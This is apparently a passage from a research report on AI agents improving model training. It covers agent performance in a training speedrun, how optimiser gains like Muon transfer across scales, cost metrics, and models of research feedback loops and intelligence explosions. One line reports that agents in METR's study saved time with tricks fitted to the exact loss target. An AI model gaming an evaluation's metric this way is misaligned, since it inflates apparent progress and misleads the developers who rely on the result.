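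None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The best recipes combined known techniques, such as limiting the size of weight changes, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the task. The speedrun rewards small, reliable gains, and an agent that spends days on an original idea may end up with no improvement.

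### Why some agents did better

Almost every model tried the ideas that eventually won. The strong agents were better at working out which ones helped.

Weaker agents often rejected a whole family of methods after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful form of normalisation because of mistakes in its own scaling. Weaker agents also discarded gains that were too small to pass the record test individually, although several together might have passed. Stronger agents repeated borderline experiments with three seeds and ran the full eight seeds only when the odds of success seemed good enough.

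The best agents also measured the noise themselves. Prime Intellect had given them an estimate that was slightly too high. Agents checked it in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the same code with the same seed gave slightly different losses, because GPUs don't always perform a calculation in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes using the same seed can detect a smaller improvement with the same number of training runs.

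Strong agents treated a negative result as evidence only about the recipe they had tested. Opus 5 retested an optimiser setting under its newer recipe and set a record with a different value. Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous record, because a new form of normalisation had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

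Some agents saved computing time by first studying a problem on a smaller scale. Kimi K3 got a very high loss of 4.79 when it tried an optimiser called SOAP. The agent reproduced the failure in a tiny artificial problem, then found and fixed the cause, which lowered the loss to 3.57. The existing method reached about 3.31, so the agent dropped SOAP, with much better evidence than the first result had provided.

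Small simulations can also mislead. Kimi K3 made the approximation inside Muon almost mathematically exact, but in real training the loss rose from 3.287 to 3.289. The increase could be noise, but the agent had no reason to adopt the more exact version.

### Steps, time and cost

Fable 5's recipe needs 17% fewer steps than the recipe it started from. The saving in chip time depends on how long each step takes:

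**training time = number of steps × time per step**

The old recipe needed 3,290 steps and the new one 2,726, a ratio of 1.21. If each new step takes 10% longer, the run is still 9% shorter, but if each takes 21% longer, the time saving disappears. The step-counting track sets no limit on time, so an agent has no reason to avoid slow steps. Bakouch (2026), who led Prime Intellect's second experiment, describes the track's aim in the talk *the era of (auto) research* as finding the best method regardless of how long it takes.

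Muon shows how much the time per step can matter. It adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. According to the contest's own description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, a model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with the usual optimiser, and Muon adds less than 2% to the training time. These figures imply a run about a third shorter. Singular value decomposition would make the adjustment exactly but would be too slow to be useful, so Muon approximates it with a few fast 16-bit matrix multiplications.

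The time an optimiser's extra work takes also depends on how well the code spreads it across the chips. Sharing Muon's work among the eight GPUs cut the speedrun record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes in October 2024, without a better optimiser. A kernel agent could similarly make a slow optimiser worth using. Larger batches also help, because the optimiser does its work once per step, however much text the step contains.

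Records measured in time avoid this problem, since a developer pays for chip time, but they also include savings from faster code. One speedrun record fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes just because contestants upgraded PyTorch. By early November 2024, the training time had fallen from 45 to 7.8 minutes, a factor of 5.8, and the text needed had fallen from 10 billion to 1.7 billion tokens, a factor of 5.9. The time per token had hardly changed, even though several record runs had introduced faster code, because the new optimiser and architecture had added enough work per token to offset the savings.

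## When a small-scale improvement pays at full scale

Agents test their ideas on small models because each test is cheap, but a change that helps a speedrun model may do nothing for a frontier one. If the change carries over, even a 1% gain is worth millions of dollars, far more than agents spend finding it. The main cost is checking the change on larger models.

### Carrying a result to a larger model

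Developers usually test a change on a ladder of training runs, each several times larger than the last. At each size, they train one model with the old recipe and one with the new, and they can drop the change if its advantage shrinks. Going from a speedrun model to the $694 million run in the earlier example would take almost nine tenfold steps. The last few would cost too much, so the ladder stops well short of full scale.

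Developers extrapolate from smaller runs by fitting a scaling law to each recipe's results and calculating the loss it predicts for the full run. Small errors in the fit matter a great deal when the extrapolation is this long. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is 3% lower with the new recipe on a small run, but falls as C^−0.095 as compute grows, while the old recipe's falls as C^−0.100. The new recipe's advantage disappears once compute has grown 440-fold, and a difference of 0.005 in an exponent is easy to miss.

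Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of this unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, the results showed no pattern. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An agent that tests a new idea with two or three learning rates on a tiny model may therefore be measuring how well those settings happened to suit the model, rather than the value of the idea. Even with thorough tuning, Lourie and colleagues consider small runs more reliable for showing which of two designs gains on the other as models grow than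 for predicting an exact loss.

The best settings also change with model size, and a frontier run is too expensive to tune by trial and error. Developers can instead adjust the settings using a set of rules called μP (maximal update parametrisation), which is meant to keep each update's effect on a layer's output about the same at any width. Under these rules, doubling the width of every layer halves the learning rate for AdamW, the usual optimiser, but leaves it unchanged for Muon, where the rate depends on the ratio of a layer's output width to its input width.

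Bad settings can easily hide or create an apparent saving. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that a language model's loss may fall only as C^−0.05. In that case,

**relative change in compute ≈ relative change in loss / 0.05**

A loss that is 2% too high because of a poor learning rate looks like a 40% difference in compute.

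### Gains that shrink or reverse

Agents don't always notice when they have moved to a new scale. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million weights and then moved to one with 22 million. On the smaller model, dropping a technique that blends pairs of training images improved accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On the larger model, using the technique raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent had carried over its old settings and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The dataset also changed, from 10 classes to 100, so model size may not be the reason for the reversal. Either way, a simple remedy is to record the conditions under which each finding held and retest the most important findings when those conditions change.

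Some problems become serious only on large models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an Nvidia study, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with the SOAP optimiser and very large batches. To save time, the standard SOAP code refreshes part of its calculation only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the newest information when it does. On a model with 621 million weights, this made the loss oscillate, but the oscillations died down and training finished. On a model with 8 billion weights, training diverged. Refreshing the calculation at every step with current information solved the problem. A developer who looked only at the smaller model's final loss would have had little reason to expect trouble.

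Other gains depend on the rules of the contest. In METR's July speedrun study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both saved time with tricks fitted to the exact loss target. These tricks would save nothing in a frontier run, where the developer has no fixed loss target and wants the lowest loss the budget allows.

### How much of Muon's gain survived

Muon is the best-known speedrun invention to reach very large models. Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon, has about a trillion weights, roughly 8,000 times as many as a speedrun model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek adopted Muon for DeepSeek-V4, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. Kimi K2's smooth training shows that the method can work at that size, but measuring the saving would take a second run of the same size with AdamW.

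Controlled comparisons on smaller models give different estimates of how much compute Muon saves. At the high end, *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP at every size tested. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimiser separately and found a much smaller saving, with the speed-up from Muon and similar optimisers falling from 1.4× on models with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. They attribute many of the larger published figures to weak baselines. For example, changing only the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast.

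Poorly scaled settings may explain why the speed-up shrinks in larger models. Using μP and matching rules for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, Qiu and colleagues measured a steady speed-up of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Without these rules, the speed-up quickly vanished. In a 2026 follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update to it. At 1.2 billion weights, ordinary Muon still gained only about 10% over AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20% to 30%. At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the researchers had chosen both runs' settings by hand.

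On a $500 million run, a 1.1× speed-up would save about $45 million and a 1.4× speed-up about $143 million, if each FLOP cost the same with either optimiser. So even if a method clearly transferred, not knowing where in this range its speed-up fell would leave the saving uncertain by roughly $100 million.

Khona and colleagues ran the largest detailed comparison of Muon and AdamW, training models with up to 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion were active for each token, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss, and the difference mattered most with large batches, which let a developer spread a run over more chips but made AdamW unstable. Benchmark results were mixed. With Muon at twice AdamW's batch size, the 72-billion-weight model averaged 63.5 on coding, compared with 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 on mathematics, compared with 84.0. These runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, one ten-thousandth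 of the compute in the $694 million example.

Muon's extra calculation can also cancel the saving. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on training time for small language models because the standard Muon code took more than half of that time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem in image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon made more progress per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. These results depend heavily on the code. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the extra calculation per step below 10%.

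The loss comparisons also stop before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, report that with enough pretraining text, AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning. Larger models reached this point with less text per weight. If the pattern continues at frontier scale, a developer could save on pretraining and end up with a worse product, so the final check has to include the later stages of training.

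### The expenditure horizon

METR's July study also estimated the cost of finding an improvement. It introduced the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. An agent's spending includes its language model and the GPU time for its experiments.

To estimate the human cost, METR asked two speedrun contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on changes that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, which gave about 10 hours per 1%, then raised this by 58% because the model's estimates were lower than the contestants' own. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

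That figure covers records since January 2025. Earlier records cost only about $200 per 1%, largely because contestants were adopting methods others had already developed. The later cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady while training time halved. The figure is still rough because it leaves out contestants' GPU bills and most of their background reading, and because the language model's estimates for individual records agreed only weakly with the contestants' own.

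Each of the six agents could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0 because their apparent gains were noise, and the other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. At METR's rate, people could have produced Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain for about $3,750 and GPT-5.5's 1% gain for about $2,500.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thought this was partly because its setup gave agents constant access to 32 GPUs, so they had little reason to use them carefully. But it did not expect cheaper experiments to change the horizons much, because most of the gains came from early spending.

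The horizons also include changes that the speedrun's maintainer would have rejected. He would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but they produced a smaller share of the gains. If only the changes he would have accepted are counted, people could have matched Opus 4.8 for about $2,250.

The assumed human cost affects the result even more:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
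|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the human cost tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest human cost, GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of it. The dollar figures are therefore much less reliable than the finding that the agents' total gains were small.

### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent beats people on a budget of $1,000, running it ten times does not give ten times the gain. METR explains this with the apple-picking model, in which possible improvements are like apples on a tree. The agent picks faster than people but can reach fewer of the apples.

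Suppose an agent can find improvements worth 1.5% in total, and it finds half of whatever remains with each $500 spent, while people gain a steady 0.4% per $1,000. The agent has gained 1.1% after $1,000 and almost 1.5% after $3,000. People catch up at about $3,700, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A developer would do best to stop the agent at about $1,200, because after that people find the next improvement more cheaply. By then the agent has found 1.2%, which would have cost about $3,000 in human work, so the developer has saved about $1,800.

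In this model, an agent does worse relative to people if other agents have already worked on the code, because those agents will have made many of the improvements it could make. Earlier work by people doesn't have this effect. METR's starting code already included some improvements by agents, so the study may understate how much agents could improve code written only by people.

The measured curves broadly fit the model, with fast early gains followed by slow ones. However, the newer agents kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending added a roughly similar gain. Better agents may also find improvements that today's agents cannot.

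### GPU time that agents waste

Experiments cost far more than the agent's own thinking, so using GPUs better could lower the cost of both finding and checking improvements. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measures how much GPU time agents waste on nine research tasks built around recorded training runs and evaluations. A simulated GPU replays each job at its original speed and returns the original results, so the researchers know the right answer and can test agents without real GPUs.

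Eight models used only 52% of their GPU time for work needed to reach the answer and 22% for unneeded work. The GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimisers met a limit on training time and reached a low enough loss. Eight of the optimisers could be ruled out within half an hour. The agent ran all 50 available training runs to the end and found the right answer in 19 hours, with its GPUs busy 93% of the time. A careful schedule would have taken 4 hours. The whole attempt cost about $2 in tokens and $520 in GPU time.

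Telling agents to keep every GPU busy reduced some idle time but increased unneeded work. A harness, a program that controls how the agent works, was more effective. The agent first writes a plan listing the jobs it needs and the early results that would make other jobs unnecessary. Ordinary code then starts and stops the jobs, and calls the agent when a result needs judgement. Across five models, the harness removed 82% of the extra time over a careful schedule. It removed about 90% with three Claude models and 63% with GPT-6 Astra.

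These percentages probably overstate the waste in ordinary research, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents wasted time even after simpler fixes. They also adjusted the harness on the same nine tasks. The harness still relied on agents to judge when they had enough evidence and which job would take longest, and they often misjudged both. All the jobs were known in advance, so the results don't cover agents that invent new experiments as they go.

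Stopping runs early also risks discarding the better training recipe. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of optimisers can change near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. Researchers can safely eliminate a candidate based on its early loss only if early losses reliably predict final ones.

### The break-even calculation

A 1% saving on a $500 million run is worth $5 million. Opus 4.8's 1.5% saving would be worth $7.5 million if it transferred in full. The agent may have spent $10,000 on work that people could have done for $3,750, but the extra $6,250 is tiny compared with the saving.

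If V is the saving, p the probability that it transfers, K the cost of finding it and T the cost of checking it at larger scale, then

**expected profit = p × V − K − T**

With V at $5 million and K at $10,000, the search would be worthwhile at any probability p above 0.2% if checks were free. In practice, a developer can spend at most p × V − K on a check before it expects to lose money.

The value of the check has a second limit, because the developer could also adopt the change without checking it. If a change that fails to transfer would add L to the run's cost, the check is worth at most the expected loss it avoids, (1 − p) × L. The table shows the lower of the two limits for a change that would raise the run's cost by 1% or 10% if it failed.

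| Probability of transfer | Most to spend on checking, if failure costs $5 million | Most to spend on checking, if failure costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $490,000 | $490,000 |
| 50% | $2.49 million | $2.49 million |
| 90% | $500,000 | $4.49 million |
| 99% | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Checking a small-scale improvement before using it at full scale is most valuable when the outcome is uncertain or failure would be expensive, as with an optimiser that might diverge. A setting that almost certainly works and can do little harm needs only a cheap test.

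These budgets are too small for very large tests. Training one model with the change and one without it at a hundredth of full scale would cost $10 million, twice what a 1% gain could save on this run. At a thousandth of full scale, the pair would cost $1 million. That is worth paying if the probability of transfer is between about 20% and 80% and a failure would cost $5 million, but researchers would still have to extrapolate the result to a run a thousand times larger.

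Comparing one pair of large runs, with and without the improvement, might not reveal a small gain. If loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is training compute, a 1% saving in compute corresponds to a loss only 0.05% lower, or 0.001 for a model with a loss of 2. On the speedrun, the same recipe's loss varies by about 0.0013 from one seed to another. Unless large runs vary much less, the developer would need many pairs of runs to see a difference.

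Testing many changes together spreads the cost of the check. Twenty changes that each saved 1% would together save about 18%, or $91 million, if they didn't overlap. A $10 million pair of runs would then pay for itself if the package had at least an 11% chance of working. The difference in loss would be about 0.02, large enough to distinguish from noise. In practice the gains would overlap, and one harmful change could go unnoticed among nineteen useful ones. The developer would still need smaller tests to choose what goes into the package.

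## How cheaper capability feeds back into research

A developer can spend the savings from one improvement on the search for the next. If enough of these searches succeed, the cost of a given capability will fall faster than its historical trend, and the decline may keep accelerating. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that AI's contribution to research was still too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that it was growing.

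### Three loops

The algorithm loop works through the models themselves:

1. Researchers or agents find a better way to train, so the same training compute produces a more capable model.
2. The developer puts the new model to work as a research agent.
3. The new agent finds improvements that the old one would have missed, or finds them with fewer failed attempts.
4. The developer uses these improvements in the next training run.

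In the compute loop, faster kernels and more efficient runs reduce the chip time each experiment takes. The same chips can then run more experiments, some of which lead to further savings. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50%, for example, lets a laboratory run 25% more experiments on the same chips. The value of the extra experiments depends on whether research is limited by compute or by ideas.

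In the investment loop, a better model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which the developer uses to buy more chips for training and experiments. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to data cited by Cunningham and colleagues, but outside investors fund most of their spending. The loop therefore depends heavily on what investors expect. It is slower than the algorithm loop because chips and data centres take time to build.

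Nearly every technology has some feedback of this kind, so what matters is how strong it is. Some writers call any such feedback "recursive self-improvement", while others use the term only when AI improves itself with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant.

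### From Jones's equation to a condition

Their model starts from a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones:

**yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The constant λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The constant β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

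**growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β**

If λ and β are both 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves its growth rate, and the developer has to double its research staff to restore the old pace. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

The return to research, λ/β, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without measuring λ and β separately.

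AI agents change the picture because better algorithms now add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace L with R, which combines people, AI agents and experiment compute. When A rises, the remaining problems are harder, which slows progress. But the better algorithms also produce a more capable model, which raises R. The extra research effort outweighs the harder problems if

**return to research × research response × capability response > 1**

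| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | How much algorithmic efficiency eventually grows for each 1% of extra research effort | About 1 |
| Research response | How much research effort grows when models become more capable | Unknown |
| Capability response | How much more capable models become when algorithmic efficiency grows | About 6.5 |

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output divided by the percentage change in an input. Their product is the strength of the algorithm loop.

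### Calibrating the condition

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and experiment compute have all roughly tripled each year. The capability response comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the natural logarithm of their training compute. On average, scores rise 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. The paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

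Percentage changes in the ECI score aren't meaningful, so the paper defines capability as e raised to the power of the score. Each additional point then raises the natural log of capability by one. A different scale would change the research response and the capability response, but not their product.

With these values, the loop sustains itself if the research response is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself only if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

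To estimate the actual response, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

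If each point raises research effort by 9%, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points and raises effort by 48%. With a return to research of 1, effort would have to double to keep progress at the same pace. If staff and chips stayed constant and λ were also 1, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before.

In practice, staff and chips also grow, and a loop below the threshold still increases how much their growth improves algorithmic efficiency. The same equations imply that a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − s). The table applies this multiplier to a trend in which efficiency would triple each year without AI's help.

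| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop | Eventual yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3× |
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 3.6× |
| 2× | 0.28 | 4.6× |
| 4× | 0.56 | 12× |
| 12× | 1.01 | Keeps accelerating |

These are long-run rates that progress would take years to approach. They also leave out the extra research ability that models gain from larger training runs, which would make costs fall faster. Still, the cost of a fixed capability could fall much faster than in the past even without self-sustaining acceleration.

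### What would move the result

In a METR research note, two of the paper's authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part.

The fourfold gain is probably too high. It is self-reported, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. It also measures only staff productivity, while research effort includes compute. If staff account for a third of research effort, roughly their share of the cost in one estimate the paper cites, then making them four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point.

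However, the 9% is an average, and recent models may have raised productivity more per point than earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the last four points would have added about 19% each, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

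They also suggest a way to estimate the research response from spending. Earlier research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending spent on running AI agents gives the research response. Even at 30%, agents would need to account for about half of all research spending for the response to reach the threshold. No developer has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but didn't give the share itself.

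The threshold also depends on how fast research effort grew. If effort had doubled each year instead of tripling, the return to research would be about 1.6 and the threshold would fall to 9.7%, almost equal to the estimate. If effort grew faster than assumed, perhaps because developers were running many more agents, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

A faster historical rate of algorithmic progress would also lower the threshold, but only if the capability response stayed the same. The return to research multiplied by the capability response equals the ECI points that better algorithms add each year divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the calibration, a threefold yearly efficiency gain adds about 7 points a year. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues found a faster gain of about sixfold a year, but a smaller effect of compute on capability. Converted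 to the current ECI scale, these results also give about 7 points a year, so the threshold stays at 15%.

Mixing estimates from different studies can therefore mislead. Combining Ho's later guess of a tenfold yearly gain with a capability response of 6.5 would lower the threshold to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But algorithms would then add 15 points a year, more than the total rise in frontier capability in the benchmark paper, which was about 13 points a year from all causes.

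The capability response could also fall if developers stopped adding compute, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the historical gain depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

where T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. Better algorithms would have no effect until the developer had enough compute to use them. On the other hand, researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs precisely because their compute was growing. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

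### Why acceleration can be temporary

Agents help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose that training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up, and that agents can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, the overall efficiency A is given by

**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

Suppose both parts start with an efficiency of 2, so A is 1. Agents then improve A₂ while A₁ stays the same.

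| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency | Automated part's share of remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2× | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4× | 1.60 | 20% |
| 10× | 1.82 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

If the automated part accounts for half the cost, even unlimited progress on it only doubles overall efficiency, just as Amdahl's law limits the gain from a faster kernel. The feedback loop weakens as that part becomes cheaper, because further improvements to it hardly affect the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Its size depends on the automated part's initial share of the cost. With a 90% share, overall efficiency could rise tenfold before progress stalled. Agents could also restart progress by learning to improve the other part.

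The formula fits cases such as pretraining and post-training, where the total compute is the sum of the two. It doesn't fit kernels and training-run design, because their savings multiply. A 25% rise in utilisation gives the same proportional saving after a breakthrough in training methods as before it. The chip's peak speed limits the gains from kernel work.

Raising utilisation from 40% to 100%, which would take perfect kernels and chips that never had to wait, would deliver 2.5 times as much useful calculation. Better algorithms have historically saved that much compute in about ten months. A more realistic rise to 60% equals less than five months of that progress. By the calibration, it would add 2.6 ECI points and make research about 25% more productive, but it could happen only once. New chips create new kernel work, and agents can keep utilisation from falling when a developer switches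 chips. That avoids a loss at each switch, but the gains don't compound across chip generations.

Nobody knows the least compute that could train a model to a given level of capability, so there is no known limit on how far training-run design could improve. AI agents could still stop finding improvements long before reaching that minimum. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. METR's speedrun study found fast early gains and slow later ones, which is the pattern a temporary burst of progress would produce.

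Agents might also become much better at research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. The algorithm loop requires only the skills that help improve models, such as designing experiments and tuning code. Those skills could improve quickly through training on work that computers can check, while other abilities improve more slowly because the data for them is harder to collect. The compute needed for a given score in mathematics or coding might then fall much faster than the compute needed for less measurable work. The investment loop would also be weaker, because customers pay for useful work.

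### Research automation with fixed hardware

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the strength of the algorithm loop. They consider AI systems that can replace every remote research worker at a leading AI company, and they assume that the number of chips stays constant once these systems exist. Soon afterwards, the company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would jump to a faster pace. They then ask whether progress would keep accelerating.

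Full automation makes the loop stronger than in the calibration above. A software improvement might let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. If these systems do all the research and no extra experiments are needed, research effort also doubles. The research response and the capability response then multiply to at least 1, compared with about 0.56 in the calibration. Any return to research above 1 would be enough for acceleration, whereas the calibrated loop would need about 1.8.

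To estimate the return, Forethought compares how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. It collected these times for efficiency to double:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4–6 months |
| Training systems that play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems that play the video game Dota | 25 days |
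| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Running language models, measured by cost | 3.6 months |

The 8-month figure, from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is probably too long because it covers only pretraining. Single techniques applied after pretraining have often improved performance on particular tasks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The 3.6-month figure is probably too short because it is based on prices. Forethought estimates about six months for both training and running models, or a fourfold gain a year.

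The next table converts the language-model figures into returns to research. It shows results for effort that doubles or triples each year, the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite for staff growth at leading laboratories.

| Time for efficiency to double | Yearly gain | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 1.5 | 0.95 |
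| 6 months | 4× | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these returns are above 1, which is consistent with Forethought's conclusion that software progress probably outpaces the growth in research effort. But the lowest is just below 1, and the historical rates are disputed. If Whitfill's correction to the language-model trend applied in full, efficiency would have grown only 1.13× a year, and the return would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Forethought also counts only human researchers as research effort, so it attributes to them progress that may have needed more compute for experiments.

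Other kinds of software give a further reason for caution. Forethought cites a study of many families of algorithms, in which nearly half had barely become more efficient at handling large datasets over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years on average, and another quarter had doubled in less than a year on average. AI researchers may not find as much left to improve in language models, even though these have been among the faster-improving kinds of software.

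In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert estimated a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing at three times its earlier rate by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 8%.

### Loops through chips and the economy

Hardware would probably not stay constant, as Forethought acknowledges. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers two hardware loops alongside the software one, one through better chip technology and the other through greater chip production.

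Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips increases that technology's own yearly improvement by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. Neither technology can sustain acceleration alone. But when both have improved by 1%, the yearly improvement in each is 1.1% larger, so their growth rates rise.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors made growth in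 the model infinite within six years.

Real growth can't become infinite, so the six-year result is more useful as evidence that links between sectors matter than as a forecast. The conclusion held despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spread fast enough. That condition is hard to meet because many research tasks outside software involve physical work.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly extend their condition by adding the strength of the economic loops to that of the algorithm loop. With the algorithm loop at 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If we count only the route from higher output to more training compute, and assume that chip purchases rise in proportion to output, each ECI point would have to raise output by about 7%.

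That is far beyond anything measured so far for the whole economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

For a single AI company, 7% per point is less extreme. If a company triples its revenue in a year while frontier capability rises by 13 points, its revenue grows by about 9% per point. That would be enough to take the combined loops past the threshold if better models caused all the growth, but some of it comes from customers adopting existing models, so the true effect is smaller. A company also can't keep growing much faster than the economy that supplies its customers and investors. Even if it has enough money, it may not be able to build data centres. Local opposition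 led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The time each round takes

A developer has to finish one round of research and training before its new model can help with the next, whereas growth models usually treat improvement as continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. This condition makes infinite growth harder to reach than recent economic models imply.

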